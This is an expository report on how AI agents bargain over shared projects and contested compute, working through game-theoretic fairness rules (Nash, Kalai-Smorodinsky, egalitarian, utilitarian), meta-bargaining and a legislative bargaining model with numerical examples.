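# How AI agents bargain over shared projects and contested resources

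## Shared projects, contested resources and the bargaining problem

AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Developers usually build them by running a language model in a loop with tools such as a terminal, a database or a web browser. Each agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents with different principals may have to agree on how to use something that none of them can use alone, such as a joint budget or a stock of computing power. Economists studied this situation between people long before AI agents existed. Most of the concepts come from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and researchers in cooperative AI now apply them to artificial agents.

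A shared project is a use of a resource that benefits every party, though not necessarily equally. A private project benefits only one or some of the parties. Both often draw on the same contested resource, where more for one party's preferred use leaves less for another's. The parties then have to agree on how much goes to the shared project and how much to private ones. Talks can break down over this split even when every party would gain from almost any deal.

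### One hundred units of compute

Suppose agents A and B jointly hold 100 units of compute (processor time). Neither can release any of it without the other's consent, so if they do not agree, both get 0. If they agree, they can divide the units among three projects, which have the following values to the agents' principals.

| One unit spent on | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| the shared project | 3 | 1 |
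| A's private project | 2 | 0 |
| B's private project | 0 | 2.5 |

No efficient deal funds A's private project. If a plan spends a unit on it, moving that unit to the shared project gives A 3 instead of 2 and B 1 instead of 0, so both agents prefer the change. This argument doesn't compare A's gains with B's, and it doesn't depend on any view of fairness. It doesn't rule out B's private project, because when a unit moves from there to the shared project, A gains 3 but B loses 1.5.

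That leaves one number to negotiate, the fraction *s* of the compute that goes to the shared project. The rest goes to B's private project. A gets 300*s*, and B gets 100*s* + 250(1 − *s*) = 250 − 150*s*.

| Fraction *s* on the shared project | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 250 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 212.5 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 175 |
| 0.75 | 225 | 137.5 |
| 1 | 300 | 100 |

On a graph with A's payoff on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, these plans form a straight line from (0, 250) to (300, 100). If the agents may also fund A's private project or leave units idle, the possible outcomes fill a four-sided area with corners at (0, 0), (200, 0), (300, 100) and (0, 250). The line is the upper right edge of this area and is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. Adding A's payoff to twice B's shows that no outcome lies beyond the line.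 Each unit spent on the shared project adds 3 + 2 = 5 to this sum, each unit on B's private project also adds 5, and each unit on A's private project adds only 2. The sum therefore cannot exceed 500, and every plan on the line reaches that maximum.

The corner at (0, 0) is the disagreement point, which is what each agent gets if they reach no agreement. Every plan on the frontier with *s* above 0 leaves both agents better off than no deal, but B gets at least 100 from any efficient deal, while A gets almost nothing if *s* is close to 0. At *s* = 0, the plan B likes best, A does no better than with no deal.

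A bargaining problem is a situation with several efficient agreements that the parties rank differently. John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described it as an opportunity "to collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way". *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) defines the problem formally as the set of payoff pairs that the parties can reach, together with the pair they receive without agreement. The set has to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two possible outcomes. Nash justified this with lotteries. A fair coin that decides between *s* = 0 and *s* = 1 gives A an expected 150 and B an expected 175, the same amounts that *s* = 0.5 gives them for certain. The coin adds nothing here because compute is divisible, but it would matter if the shared project were a single training run that either happens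 or does not.

Nash also pointed out that these payoffs have no natural scale. Multiplying all of B's values by ten changes neither B's preferences nor the list of efficient plans. A payoff of 300 to A and 100 to B therefore does not show that A gains more from the deal, unless both numbers measure something comparable, such as money.

The conflict depends on B's private project. If that project didn't exist, or if it were worth less to B than the 1 per unit B gets from the shared project, both agents would put all 100 units into the shared project. If the shared project were removed instead, the agents would have to divide the units between their private projects, and an even split would give A 100 and B 125. With the shared project available, an even split between it and B's project gives A 150 and B 175. The shared project therefore makes both agents better off, but they still disagree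 about how many units to put into it.

If the values were all in one currency and A could pay B, the two would do best to run only the shared project, worth 400 in total, and then negotiate the payment. In Nash's treatment of bargaining with money, the parties likewise pick the exchange with the largest total gain and divide that gain by a transfer. Agents that cannot pay each other have to settle everything through how they divide the compute.

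### Coordination, social dilemmas and bargaining

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, a course text, sorts encounters between agents by whether their objectives are fully shared, fully opposed, or mixed, meaning that they partly overlap and partly conflict. The case of A and B is mixed. So is the prisoner's dilemma, but the two go wrong for different reasons and need different remedies. The difference is easiest to see by starting with a game that has no conflict.

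Suppose the agents agree on how to use the compute and only have to send it to the same data centre, East or West. Each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B: East | B: West |
|---|---|---|
| **A: East** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: West** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls this a pure coordination problem. It has more than one efficient equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither agent gains by switching alone), and the agents have no preference among them, but they can still fail to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports a driving simulation with two versions of GPT-3.5, one fine-tuned on the American convention of yielding to the right for an emergency vehicle and the other on the Indian convention of yielding to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40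 runs, while models without this fine-tuning failed in 2 of 40. The test is small and the models are old, and it represents encounters in which neither agent can announce a convention first. Agents that can talk can easily solve the problem by having one announce a choice and the other follow, since the first has no reason to lie and the second has no reason to deviate.

The compute case needs different rules to become a social dilemma. Each agent now controls 50 units and can use them without the other's consent. A unit spent on the shared project is now worth 1.5 to each agent, and a unit spent on an agent's private project is worth 2 to that agent.

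| | B: shared | B: private |
|---|---|---|
| **A: shared** | 150, 150 | 75, 175 |
| **A: private** | 175, 75 | 100, 100 |

Whatever B does, A gets 25 more by going private, and the same holds for B. Both therefore go private and get 100 each, although they could have had 150 each. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) describes this in terms of regret. Mutual defection is the only outcome of the prisoner's dilemma in which neither player could have done better by changing only their own choice, yet mutual cooperation is better for both. The difficulty is the temptation to defect. It is clear what cooperation would consist of, because only one outcome in the table is better for both sides than mutual defection. Stastny and colleagues note that this makes it relatively easy for principals who build their agents separately to aim for the same outcome.

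Even so, language-model agents have had trouble preserving shared resources. In GovSim, a 2024 benchmark that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes, groups of agents fished a lake, grazed a common pasture or managed industrial pollution. The most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

Under the original rules, nothing happens without consent. Each agent now names one of two plans: put all the compute on the shared project, or split it equally between the shared project and B's project. The compute becomes available only if the agents name the same plan.

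| | B: all shared | B: half and half |
|---|---|---|
| **A: all shared** | 300, 100 | 0, 0 |
| **A: half and half** | 0, 0 | 150, 175 |

Neither agent has a reason to cheat here. If one is going to name "all shared", the other does best by naming it too, so a way to punish defectors would not help. The danger is that A names "all shared" and B names "half and half", in which case both get 0 even though each named an efficient agreement. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this miscoordination and describes the risk as especially large in bargaining problems. Talking first helps less than it did with the data centres, because each agent wants to announce its choice and have the other follow.

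Some bargaining problems are symmetric, so a coin toss that both agents can see treats them equally and wastes nothing. Stastny and colleagues give an example in which the two agreements have payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3). The compute case is not symmetric, because A can get 300 while B gets 100, but no plan gives B 300. Stastny and colleagues use a smaller game with the same structure, in which the agreements have payoffs of (4, 1) and (2, 2). The first has the larger total, and the second leaves the worse-off agent with more. Likewise, if the units are comparable, "all shared" has the larger total (400 against 325) and "half and half" has the higher minimum (150 against 100). Each choice follows a reasonable principle, and economists' formulas for fair agreements give different results in such cases.

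Fairness can at least rule out some efficient agreements. Stastny and colleagues imagine two possible agreements, with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are efficient, but the second has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality, so no impartial formula would choose it. It would be hard to argue that an agent holding out for it was acting on principle. Disputes are harder to settle when both sides can defend their demands.

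International politics offers a precedent. Krasner, a political scientist, studied how states handled broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing from satellites. He found that the problem was "disagreements over which point along the Pareto frontier should be chosen", not a failure to reach the frontier. He explained the results by the states' interests and relative power, which is a reason not to assume that whoever has the better argument about fairness will get the better deal.

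*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "conflict" for all of these failures, defining it as any outcome off the Pareto frontier when motives are mixed. By this definition, two agents are in conflict if they both go private in the dilemma, if they reach an impasse (a negotiation that ends without a deal), or, more surprisingly, if they sign an agreement to use compute on A's private project.

### Where AI agents face bargaining problems

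Procurement is the clearest existing case. A buyer and a supplier both gain from a sale at any price within some range, and the price determines who gains more. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's system agrees on replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval, while at Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes AI negotiators at Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as running at scale and signing binding terms. These systems bargain for one company with its trading partners, which differs considerably from two agents deciding together what to fund.

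Agents also compete for compute today, mostly without bargaining. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) distinguishes customers who pay for dedicated or reserved capacity from those on a standard tier, who share capacity and see their speed vary with the load. Agents on the standard tier compete for the same processors, but fairness here concerns how the serving system divides capacity, and a provider can impose a rule for that without the agents' agreement.

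So far, agents that do negotiate over such resources exist mainly in research. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), two agents represent two virtual networks on the same equipment, one for mobile broadband and one for traffic that cannot tolerate delay. They exchange proposals until they agree on how to divide bandwidth and processor capacity within the totals available. Each unit of capacity serves only one network, so the resources are contested and there is no shared project. *MAGPIE* (2025), a set of privacy tests, includes a negotiation among teams over 200 graphics processors in three regions. The agent for a team that trains a large language model gets the top score for quantity with 90 processors or more and the bottom score with fewer than 75. It also has private information about its needs, whereas Nash assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences.

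The largest experiment with AI on both sides is probably a competition reported by PYMNTS, in which researchers led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro of MIT Sloan ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents from over 40 countries. Opposing agents routinely walked away from one instructed to care only about winning. Current systems can therefore reach an impasse, at least in a competition where no principal's money is at stake.

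DiGiovanni's June 2026 essay, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, lists the allocation of compute among stakeholders as one of the things that advanced AI systems might bargain over in the future. Others are legal settlements and the specification of a successor system that several parties train jointly. The specification would describe in writing how the successor should behave. The successor could be a shared project for all the parties, but they would contest each clause that favours one party's wishes over another's. DiGiovanni focuses on the binding commitments that such agents might make before they start to talk.

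*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) analyses a version of the jointly built system in which two parties, such as states, companies or a couple buying a domestic robot, negotiate over the policy that one machine will follow for both. Critch proves that if the parties hold different beliefs about the world, it is generally inefficient to give each party a fixed weight and have the machine maximise the weighted sum of their payoffs. An efficient policy is one that evaluates each party's payoffs using that party's own beliefs and, over time, gives more priority to the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed. Both parties can accept these terms in advance because each expects its own beliefs to predict better.

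In Critch's case, parties that fail to agree can each obtain a machine of their own, so the disagreement point is not zero. He expects them to do this more often if the negotiation is difficult or complicated. A couple could end up with two robots that quarrel, and two nations could enter an arms race that leaves each less time to check that its system is safe.

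## Why reasonable fairness rules pick different deals

Every way of dividing the compute between the shared project and B's private project is efficient, so A and B need a criterion other than efficiency to choose one. Game theorists offer bargaining rules for this purpose. A bargaining rule is a formula that takes the disagreement point and the payoffs the parties could reach, and returns one agreement. Many rules select the agreement that maximises a welfare function, which ranks outcomes for the group.

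Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, distinguishes between using a rule to predict a deal and using it to recommend one. Nash offered his rule as a prediction of what two rational and equally skilled bargainers would agree to. An arbitrator would use a rule to recommend a deal, and so would a developer who has to decide in advance which deals an agent should propose and accept.

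### Four rules and the case for each

In the table below, *a* and *b* are the payoffs to A and B, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ are their payoffs without a deal. Similarly, *a*₁ is the most A could get from a deal that leaves B no worse off than without one, and *b*₁ is the equivalent for B.

| Rule | Which efficient agreement it selects | Must A's and B's payoffs share a scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the one with the largest *a* + *b* | yes |
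| Nash | the one with the largest (*a* − *a*₀) × (*b* − *b*₀) | no |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the one where (*a* − *a*₀)/(*a*₁ − *a*₀) equals (*b* − *b*₀)/(*b*₁ − *b*₀) | no |
| Egalitarian | the one where the smaller of *a* − *a*₀ and *b* − *b*₀ is largest | yes |

Economists defend rules like these with axioms, which are properties a good rule should have. All four rules select efficient agreements and are impartial, meaning that if A and B swapped positions, they would also swap payoffs. Stastny and colleagues treat both properties as relatively uncontroversial, and the disagreement is over the other axioms.

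The utilitarian rule counts a gain of 1 as equally good whoever receives it. Kıbrıs points out that the rule ignores the disagreement point, so it can pick a deal that leaves one agent worse off than walking away. Considering only deals that leave nobody worse off than no deal avoids this problem.

Nash wanted a rule that does not depend on the scale of either agent's payoffs. The product of gains has this property, since doubling all of B's payoffs doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. He also required that if the agents would pick a certain deal from a list, they should still pick it when some of the other deals become impossible. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash argued that two agents who regard a deal as fair should be willing to promise not to pursue the others. He proved that maximising the product of gains is the only rule that meets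 both requirements along with efficiency and symmetry. Researchers have also proposed this rule as a way to fund many projects from one budget.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence with the requirement that an agent should not end up with less when new options appear that leave the other side's best possible payoff unchanged. Nash's rule fails this test. Suppose 100 units can go to a private project of A's, worth 4 a unit to A, to a private project of B's, worth 4 a unit to B, or to a shared project worth 3 a unit to each. Nash's rule puts everything into the shared project, and each agent gets 300. Then a second version of the shared project becomes available, worth 4 a unit to A and 2.8 to B. Nash's rule now puts all the units into the new version, for payoffs of 400 and 280, so B loses 20 because the group has gained a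 better option. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule combines the new version with B's private project and gives each agent about 308.

Kıbrıs traces the egalitarian rule to Kalai's 1977 paper *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. Under this rule, nobody loses when the parties gain new options, which is a stronger guarantee than the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule offers. But to use it, someone has to decide how much of A's payoff equals one unit of B's.

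### The compute example, solved

If a fraction *s* of the compute goes to the shared project, A gets 300*s* and B gets 250 − 150*s*. Both get 0 without a deal.

The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of the two payoffs. That sum is 250 + 150*s*, which grows with *s*, so the rule assigns all 100 units to the shared project.

Nash's rule maximizes the product of the two gains, 300*s* × (250 − 150*s*), or 75,000*s* − 45,000*s*². The slope of this product is 75,000 − 90,000*s*, which is zero at *s* = 5/6, so the shared project gets 83.3 units.

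The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses each agent's best possible payoff, which is 300 for A (at *s* = 1) and 250 for B (at *s* = 0). A gets a fraction *s* of its best payoff, and B gets (250 − 150*s*)/250 = 1 − 0.6*s* of its own. The rule picks *s* = 0.625, where the two fractions are equal and each agent gets 62.5% of its best payoff.

For the egalitarian rule, set the payoffs equal. If 300*s* = 250 − 150*s*, then *s* = 5/9, or 55.6 units.

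| Rule | Units on the shared project | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100 | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Nash | 83.3 | 250 | 125 | 375 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 62.5 | 187.5 | 156.25 | 343.75 |
| Egalitarian | 55.6 | 166.7 | 166.7 | 333.3 |

Nash's axioms lead to the same answer as the calculus. Doubling B's payoffs cannot change the deal, because their scale is arbitrary, and it makes the two agents' payoffs add up to 500 everywhere on the frontier. If the agents could reach every division of this 500, including 500 for A and nothing for B, their positions would be symmetric, and the only efficient and symmetric deal would give each of them 250. A cannot actually get more than 300, but 250 each is still possible, so it remains the answer by independence of irrelevant alternatives. Halving B's payoff to return to the original scale gives 250 for A and 125 for B.

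Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule differs because it takes into account A's best possible payoff, which is 300. Suppose A's private project becomes worth 4 a unit to A instead of 2, raising that best possible payoff to 400. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now puts 74.1 units into the shared project and gives A 222.2 and B 138.9. B loses about 17, even though the deal still spends nothing on A's private project. The Nash and egalitarian deals do not change. As Kıbrıs notes, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule ensures that better options don't make one side worse off only when the other side's best possible payoff stays the same. Stastny and colleagues are therefore too generous in listing it among the rules under which better options never make anyone worse off.

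Scale matters only for the rules that compare payoffs between agents. If B's values are all multiplied by ten, Nash's rule still gives the shared project 83.3 units and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still gives it 62.5. The utilitarian rule moves everything to B's private project, where the numbers are now largest. The egalitarian rule moves everything to the shared project, because A is now the worse-off agent under every plan. B therefore has an incentive to exaggerate its numbers under the utilitarian rule and understate them under the egalitarian one. Agents whose developers wrote separate scoring functions have no common scale until somebody constructs one, whereas two companies that both count in dollars already have one, though they may still dispute whether a dollar matters equally to both.

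Rules that need no common scale for payoffs can still favour one side. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. If both sides' payoffs change in proportion to the tariff, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both set it at 0.5. If the candidate is risk-averse, with a payoff equal to the square root of the tariff, the Nash rule lowers the tariff to 0.33 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to 0.38. A risk-averse party gets a worse deal under either rule, so it has a reason to hide its risk aversion.

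### What mixing the projects adds

The next table gives the payoffs to A and then B when the agents have only some of the original projects to choose from.

| Projects available | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared project only | 300, 100 | 300, 100 | 300, 100 | 300, 100 |
| Private projects only | 0, 250 | 100, 125 | 100, 125 | 111.1, 111.1 |
| All three | 300, 100 | 250, 125 | 187.5, 156.25 | 166.7, 166.7 |

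With only the shared project there is nothing to dispute, even though A gets three times as much from it as B.

With only the private projects, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give each agent 50 units, whatever the projects are worth. This split satisfies the Kalai-Smorodinsky condition because each agent gets half of its best possible payoff. If A's project gets a fraction *q* of the units, the Nash product is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), which is also largest at one half. The utilitarian rule gives everything to B's project because it yields 2.5 per unit and A's yields 2. The egalitarian rule gives A 55.6 units to make up for the lower value of its project. At this stage, the choice between the first two rules and the last two depends only on whether to compare the agents' payoffs.

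Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule pick different deals once the shared project is added. Under Nash's rule, B gets 125 with or without the project and A gets the whole improvement, so B's developer might reasonably ask why B should consent to the project on those terms. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, A gains 87.5 and B gains 31.25. Under the egalitarian rule, each gains 55.6. Under the utilitarian rule, A gains 300 and B loses 150.

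The two rules pick different deals because the shared project benefits B even when A gets everything it wants. When only private projects are available, A's best outcome leaves B with 0. Adding the shared project raises that to 100, which A cannot take for itself. This limits A's best possible payoff, which affects the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal but not the Nash deal.

The rules can agree even when there are both shared and private projects. Suppose each private project is worth 3 a unit to its owner and the shared project is worth 2 a unit to each agent. Each agent would rather spend a unit on its own project, so they still compete for the compute, but all four rules put all 100 units into the shared project and both agents get 200. The rules disagree if only the split of the shared project's benefit changes, so that A receives 3 a unit and B receives 1. The utilitarian rule still gives the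 shared project all 100 units, but Nash's rule gives it 75, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give it 60. These last two coincide here because each agent's best possible payoff is 300.

The rules can still pick different deals when the shared project benefits both agents equally. Suppose it is worth 2 per unit to each agent, and the private projects keep their original values of 2 and 2.5. Three of the rules fund the shared project fully, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule reserves 16.7 units for B's private project because it keeps the agents' payoffs in proportion to the most each could get, which is 200 for A and 250 for B.

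### How the fallback moves the answer

So far both agents have had nothing to fall back on. Suppose instead that a cloud provider will supply B with compute worth 100 to it if the talks fail. Every efficient deal already gives B at least 100, so all of them remain acceptable, but the fallback changes which deal some of the rules select. The Nash product is now 300*s* × (150 − 150*s*), which is largest at *s* = 0.5, and B's payoff rises from 125 to 175. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also moves to 50 units, because A's best deal now leaves B with no gain over its fallback, as it did when only private projects were available. The egalitarian rule moves to 33.3 units, where each agent gains 100. The utilitarian rule still puts all 100 units into the shared project.

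Control over the compute can matter even more. Suppose the project values are the original ones, but each agent owns 50 units and can spend them as it likes if there is no deal. A funds the shared project, because it gets 3 a unit there and only 2 from its private project. B funds its private project, because it gets 2.5 a unit there and only 1 from the shared project. A gets 150 in total, and B gets 175, of which 50 comes from A's units and 125 from its own.

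This outcome lies on the frontier, so any change that helps one agent hurts the other. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all start from the disagreement point and leave the agents there. The utilitarian rule would still move B's 50 units to the shared project, but B would lose 75 and so has no reason to agree. The earlier dispute over how to divide the compute arose because neither agent could release any of it alone. Once each controls half, the other three rules all give the same result. An agent that expects to bargain may therefore do better by securing a right to part of the resource than by arguing for a particular rule.

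### Normative disagreement

Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for a clash between agents that follow different but individually reasonable principles for choosing an agreement. They are thinking of principals who each train their own agent separately, using the welfare function they consider fair. In the earlier case where both agents get 0 without a deal, A might insist on Nash's rule and B on the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. A would then propose 83.3 units for the shared project and B would propose 62.5. If neither will sign anything else, both get 0. A would have received 62.5 more under its own rule than under B's, but it gave up at least 187.5 by refusing B's deal. B would have received 31.25 more under its own rule than under A's, but it gave up at least 125 by refusing A's deal.

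Principals could prevent their agents from clashing over fairness rules by giving them the same rule before deployment, but they would first have to agree on which one. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) chose Nash's rule in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*. They trained a model to propose payoffs for negotiating parties. As the model generates a proposal, their method steers it towards a higher Nash product and away from deals that are worse than a party's fallback. It scored 99.45% on their measure of Nash efficiency in artificial cases, but 54.24% and 88.67% on two collections of human negotiations. They justify the target with Nash's four axioms, but a developer who preferred the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule could also cite four axioms, three of which are the same.

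An appeal to fairness is also hard to distinguish from self-interest. A does best under the utilitarian rule, then Nash's, then the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and finally the egalitarian one, and B's order is the reverse. If each agent argues for the rule that gives it the most, the exchange will sound like a debate about ethics. The deal an agent wants doesn't reveal its reasons either. Kıbrıs explains that without the symmetry axiom, Nash's other axioms permit any rule that, when both fallbacks are 0, maximises *a* to the power *p* times *b* to the power 1 − *p*, where *p* is A's bargaining power. In the compute example, *p* = 3/8 produces the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal and *p* = 1/3 produces the egalitarian one. Someone who believes in equal gains and someone who thinks B is twice as powerful as A would therefore ask for the same 55.6 units.

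Agents can follow the same rule and still disagree. Stastny and colleagues mention that agents may differ over what a reasonable agent should believe. If A expects B to gain more from the shared project than B expects, they will draw different frontiers and get different answers from the same formula.

### Averaging the rules or tossing a coin

If the agents split the difference by averaging the four allocations, the shared project gets 75.3 units, but they could still disagree about which rules to include in the average. Peitler (2023) argues against both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and in favour of relative utilitarianism, which puts each agent's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 before adding them. With no deal as 0 and each agent's best possible payoff as 1, this rule gives the shared project all 100 units. Adding it to the other four raises the average to 80.3, so A would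 want it included and B would not.

Agents also have a reason to change their proposals if they know the proposals will be averaged. Naeve-Steinweg (1997), in *The Averaging Mechanism*, analysed a step-by-step procedure in which each agent names a rule. Whatever the other does, an agent's best choice is its own dictatorial rule, which gives it as much as possible and leaves the other with only its disagreement payoff. The outcome is the discrete Raiffa solution, another established bargaining rule. It moves each agent halfway from its disagreement payoff to the best it could get, treats the results as the new disagreement payoffs, and repeats. In the compute example, the payoffs move from 0 and 0 to 150 and 125, and then to 200 and 150, which is on the frontier. The shared project gets 66.7 units, an allocation that none of the original four rules selected.

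A coin toss has the same problem. In the smaller game from Stastny and colleagues, with agreements worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), a fair coin gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Their product is 4.5, against 4 for either agreement alone, and no other odds give a higher product, so Nash's rule selects the fair coin. A utilitarian can object that the expected total is 4.5 when (4, 1) would give 5, and an egalitarian that the worse-off agent expects 1.5 when (2, 2) would give it 2. Peitler objects because he holds that randomising over actions should never strictly improve on a rational choice among them.

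Economists call the study of such procedures meta-bargaining. One of its best-known results favours Nash's rule. In van Damme's game (*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, 1986), each agent names a rule. If the rules give different deals, neither agent may receive more than its own rule gave it, and the agents apply both rules again to the options that remain. Suppose A names Nash's rule and B names the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. A can now get at most 250 and B at most 156.25. Nash's deal of 250 and 125 is still available, so A's rule gives the same answer. B's rule depends on each agent's highest possible payoff, and because these have changed, it now gives B only 138.9. B's figure falls to 131.6 and 128.2 in the next two rounds and continues towards 125. Kıbrıs reports that, for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both agents to name Nash's rule. Trockel (2002), in *A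 universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, reached a similar result with a game that allows every rule and any number of parties.

An agent that prefers another rule can reject the procedure. Van Damme's game keeps removing options, which suits a rule that ignores the loss of options it did not select. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that the game can also produce inefficient outcomes, and proposed a modification that still supports Nash's rule. Other procedures support other rules. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, also by Naeve-Steinweg, includes one under which only the egalitarian rule is always an equilibrium. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, describe a negotiation in which players make claims, then may revise them or issue an ultimatum. It leads to Nash's deal if the players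 can make no revisions and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal if they can make every revision. In the compute example, whether agents may revise their claims would thus make a difference of 62.5 to A.

Stastny and colleagues' definition of norms allows for this. It includes higher-order norms for choosing among norms, which can also differ between agents. They suggest training agents to deliberate together about which axioms should apply. That might help where the choice depends on facts the agents can check, such as whether both principals measure their gains in money. It would help less with whether A's unused options should count, on which Nash disagreed with Kalai and Smorodinsky.

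## How the power to propose diverts money from shared projects

None of the four fairness rules depends on who makes the first offer. But in many negotiations, one party drafts a complete plan that the others can only accept or reject. This happens when a legislature votes on a spending bill it cannot amend, or when one software agent draws up the allocation for a group. The drafter can use this position to move part of a joint budget from a shared project to a private one.

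In *Bargaining in Legislatures over Particularistic and Collective Goods*, Volden and Wiseman (2007) modelled this for a legislature that splits one budget between a collective good (a shared project, in this report's terms) and private projects for its members' districts. They extended Baron and Ferejohn's 1989 model, in which legislators could fund only private projects.

### The model and its three outcomes

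The legislature has an odd number of members, *n*, and a budget of 1. A plan puts an amount *y* into the shared project and an amount *xᵢ* into the private project of each member *i*, whose payoff is α*xᵢ* + *qy*. A unit of spending on the shared project is therefore worth *q* to every member, while a unit on a private project is worth α to its owner and nothing to anyone else.

In each round, a member chosen at random, with equal odds for everyone, proposes a plan. If a majority votes yes, the plan takes effect and the talks end. If not, the budget shrinks to δ times its value and another random draw picks the next proposer. With δ = 0.8, each failed vote reduces the remaining budget by a fifth. Volden and Wiseman note that δ can also stand for the chance that the talks continue to another round.

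A unit of spending produces a total of *qn* on the shared project and α on a private one, so funding only the shared project gives the largest total whenever α is below *qn*. The legislature's decision depends on α in a different way.

If α is below *q*, even the proposer would rather fund the shared project than its own, so all the money goes to the shared project and everyone votes yes.

In the mixed case, where α lies between *q* and *q*(*n* + 1)/2, the proposer prefers its private project but needs votes. It puts just enough into the shared project to win them and spends the rest on its private project. All members still vote yes, because they all benefit from spending on the shared project.

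If α is above *q*(*n* + 1)/2, the shared project gets nothing. The proposer gives a fraction δ/*n* of the budget to each of (*n* − 1)/2 randomly chosen members, which is enough for a bare majority, and keeps the rest.

The amounts in the mixed case follow from one comparison. Suppose every proposer keeps *x* and puts 1 − *x* into the shared project. A member who votes yes gets *q*(1 − *x*). If the plan fails, the member gets the same amount from the next plan and has a chance of 1/*n* of being the proposer who keeps *x*, but the delay shrinks all of this by δ. The member therefore votes yes if

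*q*(1 − *x*) ≥ δ[*q*(1 − *x*) + α*x*/*n*].

The proposer raises *x* until the two sides are equal. The shared project then gets

*y* = δα / (*qn*(1 − δ) + δα).

The next table shows the results for three members with *q* = 1 and δ = 0.8. In every row, spending everything on the shared project would give each member 1, for a total of 3.

| α | Shared project's part of the budget | Proposer gets | Others get | Total |
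|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 1 | 1 each | 3 |
| 1.2 | 61.5% | 1.077 | 0.615 each | 2.308 |
| 1.5 | 66.7% | 1.167 | 0.667 each | 2.5 |
| 1.8 | 70.6% | 1.235 | 0.706 each | 2.647 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 1.833 | 0.667 and 0 | 2.5 |

Volden and Wiseman call the last four outcomes inefficient because their totals fall short of the maximum. In the mixed case, however, the outcome is on the Pareto frontier once the proposer is known, since the proposer would lose α − *q* for each unit of money moved back to the shared project. Cardona and Rubí-Barceló (2012), in *On the optimality of bargaining outcomes in the Collective-Particularistic multilateral bargaining game*, distinguish efficiency before the proposer is drawn from efficiency afterward. Before the draw, when no member knows who will propose, each expects 0.833 at α = 1.5. All three would prefer a guarantee that the shared project gets everything,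 which would give each of them 1.

### Why the other members vote yes

At α = 1.5, a member who is not the proposer gets 0.667. If the plan fails, the next proposer will also keep a third of the budget. The member then has one chance in three of getting 1.167 and two in three of getting 0.667, an average of 0.833. After the 20% loss from delay, this is worth 0.667, the same as the current offer. Voting no won't lead to a fully funded shared project, because no future proposer would offer one.

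The members would do better if they could all promise to reject any plan that includes private spending. But whoever became the proposer would want to break the promise, and the others would then face the same choice as before. Volden and Wiseman consider only equilibria in which members ignore what happened in earlier rounds, so nobody can punish a proposer for a greedy plan. They acknowledge that without this restriction, threats of punishment could support many other outcomes, so the prediction is less certain for groups that record past proposals and respond to them.

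Members can hold out only because they might propose next. If the same member proposed in every round, the others would compare *q*(1 − *x*) now with δ*q*(1 − *x*) later. They would do better to vote yes whatever *x* was, so in the mixed case the permanent proposer could keep almost the whole budget.

### Why a more valuable shared project can get less

In the mixed case, the shared project gets a smaller share of the budget when members value it more. When α falls from 1.5 to 1.2, private projects lose value relative to the shared one, yet the shared project's share falls from 66.7% to 61.5%. Improving the shared project directly also lowers its share, to 64.5% if *q* rises from 1 to 1.1 while α stays at 1.5. The other members' payoffs still rise in that case, from 0.667 to 0.710, but the proposer's rises more, from 1.167 to 1.242.

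Members who care more about the shared project lose more when it is delayed and are less attracted by the chance to fund their own private projects later. The proposer can therefore win their votes with less shared spending.

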